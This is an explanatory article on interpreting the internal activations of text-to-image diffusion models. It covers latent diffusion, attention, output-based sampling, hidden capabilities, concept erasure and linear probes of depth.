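# Interpreting the internal representations of text-to-image models

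## What happens inside a text-to-image model, and what can be inspected?

A text-to-image model is a machine-learning system that takes a written description, the prompt, and produces a picture that matches it. Examples include Stable Diffusion, FLUX and OpenAI's GPT Image. Researchers have most closely studied one kind, the diffusion model, which starts from random noise and turns it into a picture over a few dozen passes through one large neural network.

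In each pass, every layer of the network outputs a large array of numbers called activations, also known as internal or hidden states. Interpretability researchers read and alter these activations to find out what information a model carries about an unfinished image, and which parts of that information affect the final image. In output-based analysis, which is simpler, researchers assess a model only from the images it produces for chosen prompts.

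Following one prompt through the model helps show what can be inspected. The prompt "a lighthouse at dusk" specifies an object and a time of day but leaves almost everything else open, such as the colour of the tower, the state of the sea and the viewpoint. Each open attribute that the model fills in is an implicit choice, and much of the research concerns how these choices arise.

### From prompt to picture

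Stable Diffusion and most of its successors are latent diffusion models, a design introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). Most of the bits in a digital image encode details that people can barely perceive, but a diffusion model that works on raw pixels has to process all of them. Training the strongest such models often took between 150 and 1,000 days of computing on a single V100 graphics chip. To reduce this computation, Rombach and colleagues compressed images with a separate pair of networks, an autoencoder, and ran the diffusion model only on the compressed versions, called latents. The encoder shrinks an image to a latent, which is a small grid of numbers, and the decoder turns a latent back into an image.

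*Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) reused Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which makes the grid eight times smaller on each side and stores four numbers at each position. The autoencoder turns a 512×512-pixel picture, which has 786,432 colour values, into a 64×64 grid with 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), nearly all large image generators now work in latent space.

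For the lighthouse prompt, generation then goes like this:

1. The text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). Stable Diffusion v1 uses the text half of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions.
2. A random-number generator fills a latent with noise. At this point the latent has nothing to do with lighthouses.
3. The image network receives the noisy latent, the prompt vectors and a number for the current noise level, and predicts the noise. A sampling rule removes part of it. This is one denoising step, and the slightly cleaner latent goes back in for the next one.
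4. After the last step the decoder converts the latent to pixels. The encoder has no role here, since there is no image to compress; it did its work during training.

One prompt can give many pictures because each run starts from random noise. A different draw of noise can give a striped tower where the last draw gave a white one. Researchers can control for this randomness by repeating a run with the same prompt, starting latent and random seed, so that any difference in the picture comes from whatever they changed.

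### The noise, and the estimate of the finished image

A diffusion model learns from spoiled examples. During training, the developers take the latent of a real image, $z_0$, and mix it with Gaussian noise. In the notation of Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, the noisy latent at time $t$ is

$$z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

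As $t$ grows, the weight $\alpha_t$ on the image falls and the weight $\sigma_t$ on the noise rises. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ takes $z_t$, the time $t$ and the prompt information $c$ as input. It is trained to predict the added noise $\epsilon$ by minimizing the squared error $\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2$.

Anyone who has a prediction of the noise can solve the same equation for the image:

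$$\hat{z}_{0|t} = \frac{z_t - \sigma_t\, \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)}{\alpha_t}.$$

The decoder turns $\hat{z}_{0|t}$ into the clean-image estimate, a preview of the finished picture. Every denoising step has one, and a person can look at it directly, so it is the natural standard for judging any claim about what the activations contain.

Sampling takes more than one step because early estimates of the image are bad. A network that minimizes squared error does best by predicting an average over everything compatible with its input. When the input is nearly all noise, that average covers a huge range of lighthouses and looks like a blur. Any error in the predicted noise is also multiplied by $\sigma_t/\alpha_t$ in the estimate, and this ratio is large when little of the image is present.

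Yamamoto and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in their experiments. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) introduced this model family with a simple noise schedule called the rectified flow, in which $\alpha_t = 1 - t$ and $\sigma_t = t$, so each training image and its noise sit at the two ends of a straight line. Yamamoto and colleagues ran 28 denoising steps and recorded activations at steps 6, 13 and 21, where the noise weight was 0.913, 0.765 and 0.465. The formula magnifies an error in the predicted noise about tenfold at step 6 but shrinks it slightly by step 21.

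Models of this family differ in that their network outputs a velocity, $v = \epsilon - z_0$, which points from the image towards the noise. The clean estimate becomes $z_t - t\,v$, which is algebraically the same quantity as before. The sampler still needs many steps because the network learns an average of the velocities of all the lines that pass near a given point, so the path it follows bends. If the path were perfectly straight, a single step would be enough.

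Classifier-free guidance, which affects almost every picture these models make, strengthens the influence of the prompt. At each step, the network makes one prediction with the prompt $c$ and another with an empty placeholder $\varnothing$ in its place, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them. Peebles and Xie write the guided prediction as $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + s\,(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing))$, where a scale $s$ of 1 gives ordinary sampling and larger values push the image further towards the prompt.

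Guidance affects interpretability work because it makes each denoising step produce two sets of activations. Yamamoto and colleagues generated their images at a guidance scale of 4.5 and kept the activations from the prediction that used the prompt.

### Inside the image network

The image network comes in two main designs. Early diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion v1, use a U-Net, which consists mostly of convolutions that update each position of the grid from its immediate neighbours. The first half of the U-Net, called the encoder, shrinks the grid in stages while giving each position more numbers, and the second half, the decoder, enlarges it again. (This encoder and decoder are separate from the autoencoder's.) Attention layers at several of the stages let distant positions exchange information.

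Attention works the same way wherever it occurs. Each receiving position computes a query vector, and each possible source of information computes a key and a value. The layer compares every query with every key, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and gives each receiver the weighted sum of the values:

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V,$$

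where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors.

In cross-attention, the queries come from image positions, and the keys and values come from the prompt vectors. This is how the word "lighthouse" influences the picture. The weights a word receives across all image positions form a small grid that researchers can display as a heat map. In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the image, so the left side of the tower can influence the right side, or the sky can influence its reflection in the water.

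Peebles and Xie replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, and got better images for less computation. Their diffusion transformer cuts the latent into square patches and turns each patch into a token. A latent of side $I$ and patches of side $p$ give $(I/p)^2$ tokens, so halving $p$ quadruples the number of tokens. The tokens then pass through a stack of identical blocks, without the U-Net's shrinking and enlarging. Each block has a self-attention layer and a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) describes transformers as having replaced the U-Net in advanced diffusion models.

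The original diffusion transformer took class labels such as "golden retriever" rather than sentences. Of the ways Peebles and Xie tried to feed in the label, the best was to use it to rescale and shift the numbers inside each block, with the same function for every token. This works for a label, which describes the whole picture, but is poorly suited to a prompt such as "a white lighthouse behind a red boat", where different words apply to different parts of the picture. PixArt-α, a later model, put cross-attention back in. In Stable Diffusion 3, Esser and colleagues kept the rescaling for the noise level and a coarse summary of the prompt, but also put the text and image tokens in one sequence and ran a single attention operation over all of them, with separate weights for the two kinds of token.

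This joint attention changes what can be inspected. In a U-Net with cross-attention, the text encoder produces the prompt vectors once, and they stay fixed for the whole run. In Stable Diffusion 3, the text and image tokens exchange information, and the text vectors change from block to block. Halfway through the network, the vector that started out as "lighthouse" is an intermediate activation that also contains information from the image.

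### How large the activations are

*Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) lists the dimensions of all 16 self-attention layers in Stable Diffusion v1, so they can be compared with the blocks that Yamamoto and colleagues recorded. The last column gives the patch of a 512×512 image that corresponds to one grid position.

| Where | Layers or blocks | Grid | Numbers per position | Pixels per position |
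|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD v1, encoder level 1 | 2 | 64×64 | 320 | 8×8 |
| SD v1, encoder level 2 | 2 | 32×32 | 640 | 16×16 |
| SD v1, encoder level 3 | 2 | 16×16 | 1,280 | 32×32 |
| SD v1, bottleneck | 1 | 8×8 | 1,280 | 64×64 |
| SD v1, decoder level 2 | 3 | 16×16 | 1,280 | 32×32 |
| SD v1, decoder level 3 | 3 | 32×32 | 640 | 16×16 |
| SD v1, decoder level 4 | 3 | 64×64 | 320 | 8×8 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, every block | 24 | 32×32 | 1,536 | 16×16 |

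In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the autoencoder reduces a 512×512-pixel image to a 64×64 grid. Grouping the grid into 2×2 patches gives 32×32, or 1,024, image tokens. Esser and colleagues set the length of each token's vector to 64 times the number of blocks, so with 24 blocks it is 1,536.

One block therefore outputs about 1.6 million numbers for the image tokens in one denoising step. Across 24 blocks and 28 steps, the model outputs roughly a billion numbers for one picture of a lighthouse, not counting the text tokens or the second prediction that guidance requires. The finished picture contains fewer than 800,000 numbers. Researchers usually record only a selection of the outputs. Yamamoto and colleagues recorded three blocks at three steps, while Chen and colleagues recorded all 16 self-attention layers over a shorter run of 15 steps.

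The shape of the arrays also affects how researchers can study them. A transformer's activations have the same dimensions at every depth, so a tool built for one block can at least take activations from the others as input. In a U-Net, the dimensions change with depth. Chen and colleagues trained a separate reader for each layer and step, and had to enlarge predictions from grids as coarse as 8×8 to compare them with full-size images. After a few attention layers, any position may carry information about the entire scene, so the last column of the table doesn't mean that a position holds information only about its own patch of pixels.

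### Generators that build an image token by token

Instead of removing noise, autoregressive image generators treat a picture as a sequence of tokens and predict them one after another, much as a language model predicts words. The University of Virginia's *image generation guide* (2026) lists this as a separate approach from diffusion and flow matching (which includes rectified flow). *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) describes a recent example, the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron-Labs-Image, and notes that most widely used downloadable image models are still diffusion models.

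An autoregressive model also has layers and activations, so many of the same tools should apply. But it has no noisy latent or clean-image estimate. Halfway through a run, a diffusion model has a rough version of the whole picture, while an autoregressive model that works from the top down has finished only the upper half. A question such as "at which denoising step does the layout appear?" therefore has no direct counterpart for autoregressive models. Almost all the findings discussed below come from diffusion models and may not apply to autoregressive ones.

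### Outputs, weights and training data

What a researcher can learn depends first on what the developer has released. With access only to outputs, a researcher can send prompts and receive pictures, which is enough for output-based analysis but not for the other methods discussed here. Even then, the pictures may not reflect the model alone, because some services rewrite the prompt before the model receives it.

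Access to the weights means having the file of learned parameters and running the model on one's own machine. A researcher can then read the activations, control the starting noise, and change anything midway. Access to the training data means being able to look up the images and captions the model learned from. This matters most for memorization, where a model has stored all or part of a training image closely enough to reproduce it, because the obvious check is to find the original.

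Outsiders can currently inspect only the outputs of the best image generators. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, whose newest entries date from September 2026, ranks 165 models by Elo rating, a score computed from head-to-head comparisons. None of the top 17, which come from OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Alibaba and ByteDance, is labelled as open-weights. The best model with downloadable weights, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, ranks 18th with a rating of 1035. OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst leads with 1195 and, by the usual Elo formula, would win about 72% of direct comparisons between the two.

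Newer open releases have appeared since. Black Forest Labs announced a 5.6-billion-parameter model on 15 October in *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) and reports that it beat Qwen-Image-2.1 in internal evaluations. That comparison included none of the models at the top of the leaderboard. The company also puts the new model 91 Elo points above its FLUX.2 klein 9B, which has 941 points with Artificial Analysis. If the gain carried over to that scale (a rough assumption, as the two evaluations differ), the new model would be about level with Qwen-Image-2.1. MiniMax and Nvidia also offer image models for download, though Nvidia restricts Nemotron-Labs-Image to non-commercial research and evaluation.

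Downloadable models are therefore respectable, and some are small enough to study on ordinary hardware. One build of FLUX 3 Image Klein, for example, runs on a consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory. The larger gap is between the models people use and the ones interpretability researchers have studied. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which Yamamoto and colleagues studied in 2026, is 150th on the leaderboard. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of the version 1.4 that Chen and colleagues used, is last. Yamamoto and colleagues say they have not verified whether their findings hold for other model families or sizes. Nobody outside the companies that own the leading closed models can check whether the findings hold for those models.

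Open weights also do not imply open training data. Black Forest Labs released a base model, a faster distilled version and several compressed builds, but its announcement disclosed only that the model builds on learning from images, video and audio. More is known about the training data for Stable Diffusion v1, so Chen and colleagues could draw their test prompts from LAION-Aesthetics v2, the dataset its developers used for fine-tuning.

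### Reading and intervening

Researchers with access to a model's weights can do two kinds of internal study. One is reading, which means recording activations and working out what information they contain, without changing the run. A common tool for this is the linear probe, a linear model trained to predict a property of the picture from the activations. Another is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions.

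Intervening means changing activations during generation to test whether this affects the image. Two methods are steering, which pushes activations in a direction associated with an attribute, and activation patching, which replaces a component's activations with those from another run.

Probing and intervening answer different questions. If a probe can predict from the activations at step 5 that the lighthouse will stand on the left, the information is present at that step. But later layers may not use it, and the probe may even be relying on something that merely tends to accompany lighthouses on the left. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the high accuracy of their own probes doesn't establish that the representation causes anything in the output. Testing this requires altering the activations so that the probe's prediction moves to the right, keeping the prompt and starting noise the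 same, and checking where the lighthouse appears.

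## What do sampled images show, and what do they miss?

The simplest way to study an image generator is to generate many images and count how often a feature appears. To find out which colours a model gives lighthouses, for example, a researcher can generate 1,000 lighthouse images with different random seeds, label each by tower colour and count the labels. Unlike reading activations, this method works on closed models and directly measures what users get.

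### Prompt, sample, label, count

In an output-based study, researchers choose prompts, generate many images for each, label the images by hand or with a classifier, and compare the label frequencies with a reference. Studies of activations often start the same way. For example, *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) generated images from prompts such as "a photo of a person" and labelled them with a classifier before looking for the same attributes inside the network.

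Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, used this procedure to measure gender balance in Stable Diffusion. Their four prompts all began "A photo with the face of" and ended in a gender-neutral phrase. Human workers labelled about 2,000 of the resulting images as female or male, and CLIP labelled them too.

| Ending of the prompt | Women, hand labels | Women, CLIP labels | Distance from 50%, hand labels |
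|---|---|---|---|
| "an individual" | 18.6% | 20.3% | 0.314 |
| "one person" | 22.6% | 24.1% | 0.274 |
| "a human being" | 26.2% | 27.7% | 0.238 |
| "a person" | 54.8% | 55.6% | 0.048 |

Changing "one person" to "a person" raised the share of women by 32 percentage points. When Teo and colleagues kept the random seed fixed and changed only these words, the gender switched in some pictures while features such as the pose stayed the same. A researcher who tested only "a person" would have called the model nearly balanced. Results like these describe how a model responds to a particular prompt, and they can change a lot with wording that most people would consider equivalent.

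The last column of the table is a simple case of Fairness Discrepancy, which Choi, Grover and colleagues introduced in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (2019). It is the distance between the attribute frequencies in a model's images and those in a reference distribution:

$$\text{FD} = \left|\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{ref}}}[p(a \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[p(a \mid x)] \,\right|.$$

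Here $p(a \mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ shows attribute $a$, $p_\theta$ is the distribution of the model's images, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference distribution. Researchers estimate the averages from samples because they can't compute them exactly. *Debiasing Diffusion Model* (2025) applies the measure to Stable Diffusion. It uses equal shares for all groups as the reference and compares proportions directly, as the table does.

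A value of 0 means that the frequencies match the reference, but the choice of reference is a judgement about what the images should look like. Pictures of nurses, for example, would get a different value when compared with the actual nursing workforce than when compared with an even split. The absolute value also doesn't show the direction of the difference, so a model whose images show 80% women and one whose images show 80% men both score 0.3 against an even split.

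Errors in labelling matter more than one might expect. CLIP was right 98.7% of the time on average in the gender task, yet it overstated the share of women for "an individual" by 9% of its true value. The reason is that CLIP misread about 2.5% of men as women but only 0.2% of women as men. In 1,000 images with 186 women and 814 men, about 20 men would move into the women's count and almost no women would move out. If $\alpha_w$ and $\alpha_m$ are the classifier's accuracies on women and men, and $p$ is the true share of women, then the expected measured share is

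$$\hat{p} = p\,\alpha_w + (1-p)(1-\alpha_m).$$

Teo and colleagues solved this for $p$ to correct the measurements, which reduced the average error over the four prompts from 5.75% to 0.44%. They also found errors of at least 4.98% when they measured gender balance in two older image generators. Several debiasing papers had reported improvements smaller than these errors, from 0.3% to 2.4%, so some of that apparent progress may be measurement error.

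Estimates from sampled images also have sampling error. With 400 images and a true share near one half, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way. This is much smaller than the effect of changing "one person" to "a person", and generating more images reduces it. Sampling therefore works well for common attributes, as long as researchers vary the prompts and check the labels.

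### Rare behaviours

Sampling works much less well for things that a model seldom does. Suppose a behaviour occurs in a fraction $p$ of images and each image is an independent draw. The chance that $n$ images contain no case of it is $(1-p)^n$. For a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 images, a sample of 1,000 contains none with probability $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, a researcher needs

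$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p},$$

which is about 30,000 images.

| True rate | Chance that 1,000 images contain no case | Images needed for a 95% chance of one case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36.8% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90.5% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | about 3 million |

If a behaviour doesn't appear in a sample of 1,000 images, its rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Even lower rates matter for widely used models. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a service that produces a million images a day would produce about 100 cases a day.

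Estimating the rate also takes many more images than seeing one case. A sample of 30,000 would contain three cases on average, but could easily contain one or six. Estimating the rate to within about 10% (one standard error) takes around 100 cases, or a million images. Someone then has to find those cases among the images. A classifier with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, the same as CLIP's error rate on men, would flag about 750 ordinary images in the sample of 30,000, along with the three real cases.

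Sampling reveals a behaviour only if the researcher uses prompts that can produce it. If a behaviour occurs in half the images for one unusual prompt and in none for any other, a million images from other prompts would miss it. This is partly why copied training images are hard to find. Reading activations can have the same limitation, since each recording also comes from one run with one prompt, but it can help if the activations contain some sign of the behaviour even when the image looks normal.

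### Capabilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out

A related problem arises in testing what a model can do, rather than how often it does it. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) points out that although a successful prompt shows that the model has a capability, a failed one doesn't rule it out, because a different prompt might have worked.

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, studied this gap in a diffusion model small enough that they could control all its training data. Each training image was 32×32 pixels and showed one circle. The training set had 2,048 images each of large red, large blue and small red circles, but no small blue ones. To draw a small blue circle, the model had to combine a size and a colour that had never appeared together in training.

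The model received numbers for colour and size instead of a sentence. A small embedding network turned these into a vector $h$, which the U-Net used much as Stable Diffusion uses the prompt vectors. Park and colleagues trained five copies from different random starting points, saved them at intervals, and tried to get small blue circles out of each saved version in three ways:

- **Ordinary prompting** gave the model the usual values for "small" and "blue".
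- **Latent intervention** changed the vector inside the model to $h' = h + \alpha h_{\text{blue}} - \beta h_{\text{large}}$, which adds more of the "blue" direction and removes some of the "large" one.
- **Overprompting** left the inside of the model alone but made the input bluer than anything in training. The usual colour value for blue was (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) in red, green and blue, and the most extreme input was (0.05, 0.05, 0.95).

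A separate classifier, which had scored 100% on held-out test images, classified the results. Latent intervention and overprompting both produced small blue circles consistently in all five runs from about 6,000 training steps. Ordinary prompting reached nearly 100% accuracy in some runs after about 8,000 steps and failed in the others. Between about 6,000 and 8,000 steps, and for longer in the runs that failed, a researcher using ordinary prompts would have concluded that the model could not combine the two attributes.

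Park and colleagues describe this using cognitive science's distinction between competence (having a capability) and performance (using it in a particular situation). A bilingual person who speaks only English at work is competent in both languages, but their coworkers see them perform in only one.

The timing is good evidence that the interventions revealed a capability instead of supplying it. Before about 6,000 training steps, none of the methods worked at any of the strengths Park and colleagues tried, and stronger classifier-free guidance didn't help either. At that stage, a request for a small blue circle produced something closer to one of the training classes, such as a small red circle or a large blue one. So the interventions relied on something the network acquired fairly suddenly during training.

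To try to find what was still missing after that point, Park and colleagues took the embedding network from the end of training and put it into earlier saved versions of the model. In some runs, ordinary prompts then worked about as early as the interventions did. That would fit a U-Net that could already draw the combination and an embedding network that couldn't yet turn the prompt into the input the U-Net needed. In other runs the swap didn't help, so this explanation is at best incomplete.

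I would not read the result as showing that only internal access can reveal such capabilities.

Overprompting changes only the input, and it worked as early as the latent intervention did. Part of the gap therefore comes from poor prompting. The overprompting figures are also the best of five strengths, while the ordinary prompting figures come from a single try. Still, someone who can type only words cannot directly enter a colour value beyond the normal range.

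Incomplete captions widened the gap. In a variant with red and blue circles and triangles, Park and colleagues removed the word "red" from half of the prompts for red triangles, then asked the model for blue triangles, which were absent from the training data. Overprompting reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 training steps, while ordinary prompting still failed in three of five runs after 2,000.

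They also trained the model on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs with labelled attributes, using every combination of gender and hat-wearing except women with hats. Ordinary prompts never reliably produced women with hats in 2 million training steps, and the images ended up close to women without hats. Latent interventions did produce them, with accuracy rising at around 500,000 steps. For most of the training run, someone testing only ordinary prompts would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't generate women with hats. But the experiment compared latent interventions only with ordinary prompts, so it doesn't show whether a stronger input would have been enough here too.

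Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025), in *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, examined how such gaps depend on the training data. Their dataset had 1,000 images for each of 54 combinations of one coloured shape partly behind another, with captions such as "a red circle behind a blue triangle". They then made some concepts scarce, removed information from captions, or made two concepts always appear together. As these changes became more severe, prompting quickly got worse, while steering often still produced the requested combination. Steering became effective once the number of training images with a concept passed a fairly low threshold.

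Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found each steering vector by optimizing it on images that already contained the target combination, with the model's weights frozen. When steering succeeds, it shows that one fixed vector is enough to make the model produce the combination, but the target images helped to find that vector. When the training captions left a concept out, the model didn't separate it well from other concepts, and steering didn't work well for it. This suggests that some failures are real gaps in what the model learned.

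### Rare prompts and object counts in larger models

Park and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from simple synthetic data. In one small check on Stable Diffusion v1.4, they found that stronger prompting improved unusual combinations. In *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, using prompts for things that rarely appear in training data, such as an Eiffel Tower made of water.

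The method changes the text activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. Before each joint-attention block, it finds the main directions in which the vectors for the prompt's words vary and stretches the vectors along those directions by a factor of 1.3, which moves the vectors for "tower" and "water" further apart. A second adjustment rotates part of what remains towards the difference between the prompt and an empty prompt.

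On a benchmark of rare prompts, this raised Stable Diffusion 3's score for objects with unusual properties from 49.4 to 89.8 as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and from 33.3 to 85.2 as judged by humans. The original model was evidently much closer to being able to draw such objects than its ordinary images suggested.

Here too, better prompting can achieve most of the same gain, which was large on Stable Diffusion 3. An earlier method called R2F ("rare to frequent"), which uses a language model to guide generation through more familiar concepts, scored 89.4 with GPT-4o as the judge and 78.6 with human judges. Combining the two methods gave 90.1 with GPT-4o, hardly more than either alone. On the faster FLUX-schnell, which started at 72.3, changing the activations gave 77.5 and R2F gave 78.7. Changing the activations did, however, improve the images without rewriting the prompt.

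Counting is a harder case. Image generators often draw the wrong number of objects, and Boo, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *CountSteer* that the right number is present inside the network even when the picture shows the wrong one. They generated images with Stable Diffusion v1.5 from prompts such as "three cats" and compared 200 that had the right count with 200 that didn't. The query vectors in the cross-attention layers differed between the two groups. Pushing the vectors towards the average for correct images raised counting accuracy from 50% to 54%.

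That is weak evidence. With 100 test images, the gain is four more correct pictures, and the standard error of each percentage is about 5 points. The difference between the groups also doesn't establish that the network represents the correct count when it draws the wrong one. Boo and colleagues report that the model almost always failed for numbers above four, and they studied only one to four objects because they suspected that it lacked consistent representations of larger numbers.

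*ATHENA* (Sepehri, Mehradfar and colleagues, 2026) reports more consistent improvements across several diffusion models, particularly for larger counts. The method estimates the number of objects from intermediate representations during generation and corrects the noise prediction early in the run. This suggests that a partly generated image contains usable information about how many objects it will show. But the added procedure compares that estimate with the requested number, so it could succeed even if the model itself didn't represent the requested number correctly.

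*DifFRACT* (2026) gives direct evidence that a failed image sometimes reflects a weakness in the model's representation rather than a hidden capability. The study broke activations down into features and traced which ones influenced the image for "one red apple", "three red apples" and "five red apples". One feature on the image side became more active as the number of objects grew, so the model did represent quantity in some form. On the text side, "three" mainly activated a feature for three, but "five" activated a mixture of features for every number from two to eight, along with "several". Amplifying the feature for a given number didn't reliably produce that number of objects either. The failed images for "five" therefore point to a weakness in how the model represents that number.

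### Concepts that developers have tried to erase

Concept erasure methods edit a trained model so that it no longer generates a chosen concept, such as an artist's style. The usual test is to prompt for the concept and check whether it appears. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) used seven such methods to erase ten kinds of object and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. With ordinary prompts, classifiers detected the erased concept in an average of 0% to 4.4% of images, depending on the method.

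We can't tell from these low figures why the concept is missing, because a diffusion model produces a coherent picture even for a string of random letters. Lu and colleagues distinguish two mechanisms that could explain it. In avoidance, the edit steers the prompt toward other images, but the model may still be able to draw the concept. In destruction, the edit makes images of the concept unlikely in general, so the same prompt produces something similar instead. They found that a model can pass ordinary prompt tests and still retain the concept.

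Across the seven methods, accuracy on unrelated concepts ranged from 52.2% to 75.0%, and it was generally lower for the methods that erased their targets more thoroughly. A developer who checked only the erased concept would miss this damage, but sampling images of other things easily reveals it.

The images that replace an erased concept also give some evidence of how it was erased. Lu and colleagues found that methods closer to destruction tended to produce one consistent substitute, while methods closer to avoidance produced more varied images. They caution that avoidance can produce consistent substitutes too, so consistency alone can't show whether any one model has lost the concept or is avoiding it.

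Research on image classifiers, which label pictures instead of generating them, shows more clearly what can remain inside a network. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, used several methods to make a classifier trained on ten classes of image forget one of them. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe on its final internal layer, using the original labels for all ten classes. On the class to be forgotten, the probe was 98.2% accurate for the original model and 45.1% accurate for a model retrained from scratch without that class. For six edited models whose own accuracy on the class had fallen to almost zero, the probe's accuracy was between 46% and 83%.

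They also prove that outputs alone cannot settle the question. Suppose the last layer computes its output as $Wh$, where $h$ is the internal representation, and suppose there is a nonzero vector $z_0$ with $W z_0 = 0$. Adding $z_0$ to the representation of every image in the forgotten class leaves the output unchanged, because

$$W(h + z_0) = Wh + W z_0 = Wh.$$

Two models can therefore give identical answers on every image in the dataset while their representations differ, and a linear probe can detect the difference. The proof shows only that this can happen, but the probe results suggest that something similar happens in practice. Yong and colleagues still consider output measures useful, especially when only the developer can inspect the model.

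The high scores need to be compared with the 45.1% for the retrained model. That model never saw the forgotten class in this training, yet the probe did far better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Features learned from other images can be good enough to pick out a new class once a probe has labelled examples of it. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, found an even higher baseline in a similar experiment on the same image dataset, where a probe scored 77% on a model retrained without the class. Two of their edited models scored above 92%, which suggests that they kept information about the class. Another scored 75%, slightly below the retrained model, so its result gives no evidence that it kept any.

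Work on image generators has begun to combine both kinds of test. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) evaluates the erasure of four concepts with classifiers applied to the images and two measures of how the model's internal representations changed. Ideally, probing a generator for an erased concept would also include a baseline like the one in the classifier studies, which means retraining the generator without any images of the concept. This requires access to the training data and is very expensive for a large model.

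## Does the model represent the depth and layout of a scene?

Image generators learn from flat pictures, yet their images usually have a clear foreground and background, with distant objects appearing smaller. A network could produce these effects just by learning which patches of colour tend to appear next to each other, or it could compute something like a depth map partway through and use it to build the picture. Convincing perspective in the finished image doesn't show which method the network uses.

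Chen and colleagues tried to answer this question for Stable Diffusion v1.4 in 2023. The model is now old, but the study is still a good introduction to linear probing. Later work has extended its findings and exposed gaps in its controls.

### How the probes work

The study looked for two properties of each pixel: its relative depth and whether it belongs to the salient object, meaning whatever stands out to a viewer, such as a lighthouse against the sky.

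Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 images, each from a different prompt and starting latent, and saved the activations during generation. The images came without labels, so the researchers used two existing vision models, TRACER to mark the salient object and MiDaS to estimate relative depth. They then removed offensive images, visibly corrupted ones (about 10%), images without depth such as black-and-white comic art, and images in which TRACER found no object. That left 617 images, 246 for training the probes and 371 for testing them.

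Let $a_{l,t}$ be the output of self-attention layer $l$ at denoising step $t$. It is a grid with $c$ numbers at each position. The two probes are

$$\hat{d}_b = \text{softmax}\big(\text{Interp}(W_b\, a_{l,t})\big), \qquad \hat{d}_c = \text{Interp}(W_c\, a_{l,t}).$$

The depth probe $W_c$ multiplies each of the $c$ numbers at a position by a learned weight and adds the results to get one depth value. "Interp" then enlarges the coarse grid of depth values to 512×512 pixels. The object probe $W_b$ computes two such sums per position, one for "object" and one for "background", and the softmax turns them into probabilities. In a layer with 1,280 numbers per position, the depth probe has only 1,280 weights. Training changes only the probes' weights, not the image model. Each property needed a separate probe for every layer and step, which made 240 probes for 16 layers and 15 steps.

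The probes are deliberately simple weighted sums of the activations. A large network could work out depth from the finished pixels, as MiDaS does, so its success on activations might reflect its own computation. A weighted sum can do very little computation, so if it predicts depth well, the activations must already contain depth in an easily readable form. The weights are the same at every position, so a probe can't learn that objects tend to be in the middle of the picture unless the activations carry information about position.

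For the object probe, the score was the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between a predicted region $A$ and the labelled region $B$:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}.$$

Suppose a lighthouse covers 100 positions and the probe marks 120, of which 90 are correct. The Dice score is $2 \times 90 / (120 + 100) = 0.82$. A perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0. Plain accuracy would be misleading, since a probe that labeled everything as background would be correct for most positions in most pictures.

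For depth, the score was the root-mean-square error (RMSE), where lower is better. MiDaS estimates relative inverse depth, so the error isn't in metres.

### What the probes found in Stable Diffusion

The probes worked well, and they worked early. Scores improved sharply over the first five of the 15 steps and then levelled off.

| Source of the activations | Dice, step 5 | Depth error, step 5 | Dice, step 15 | Depth error, step 15 |
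|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Image autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Image network with random weights (best result) | – | – | 0.30 | 0.95 |

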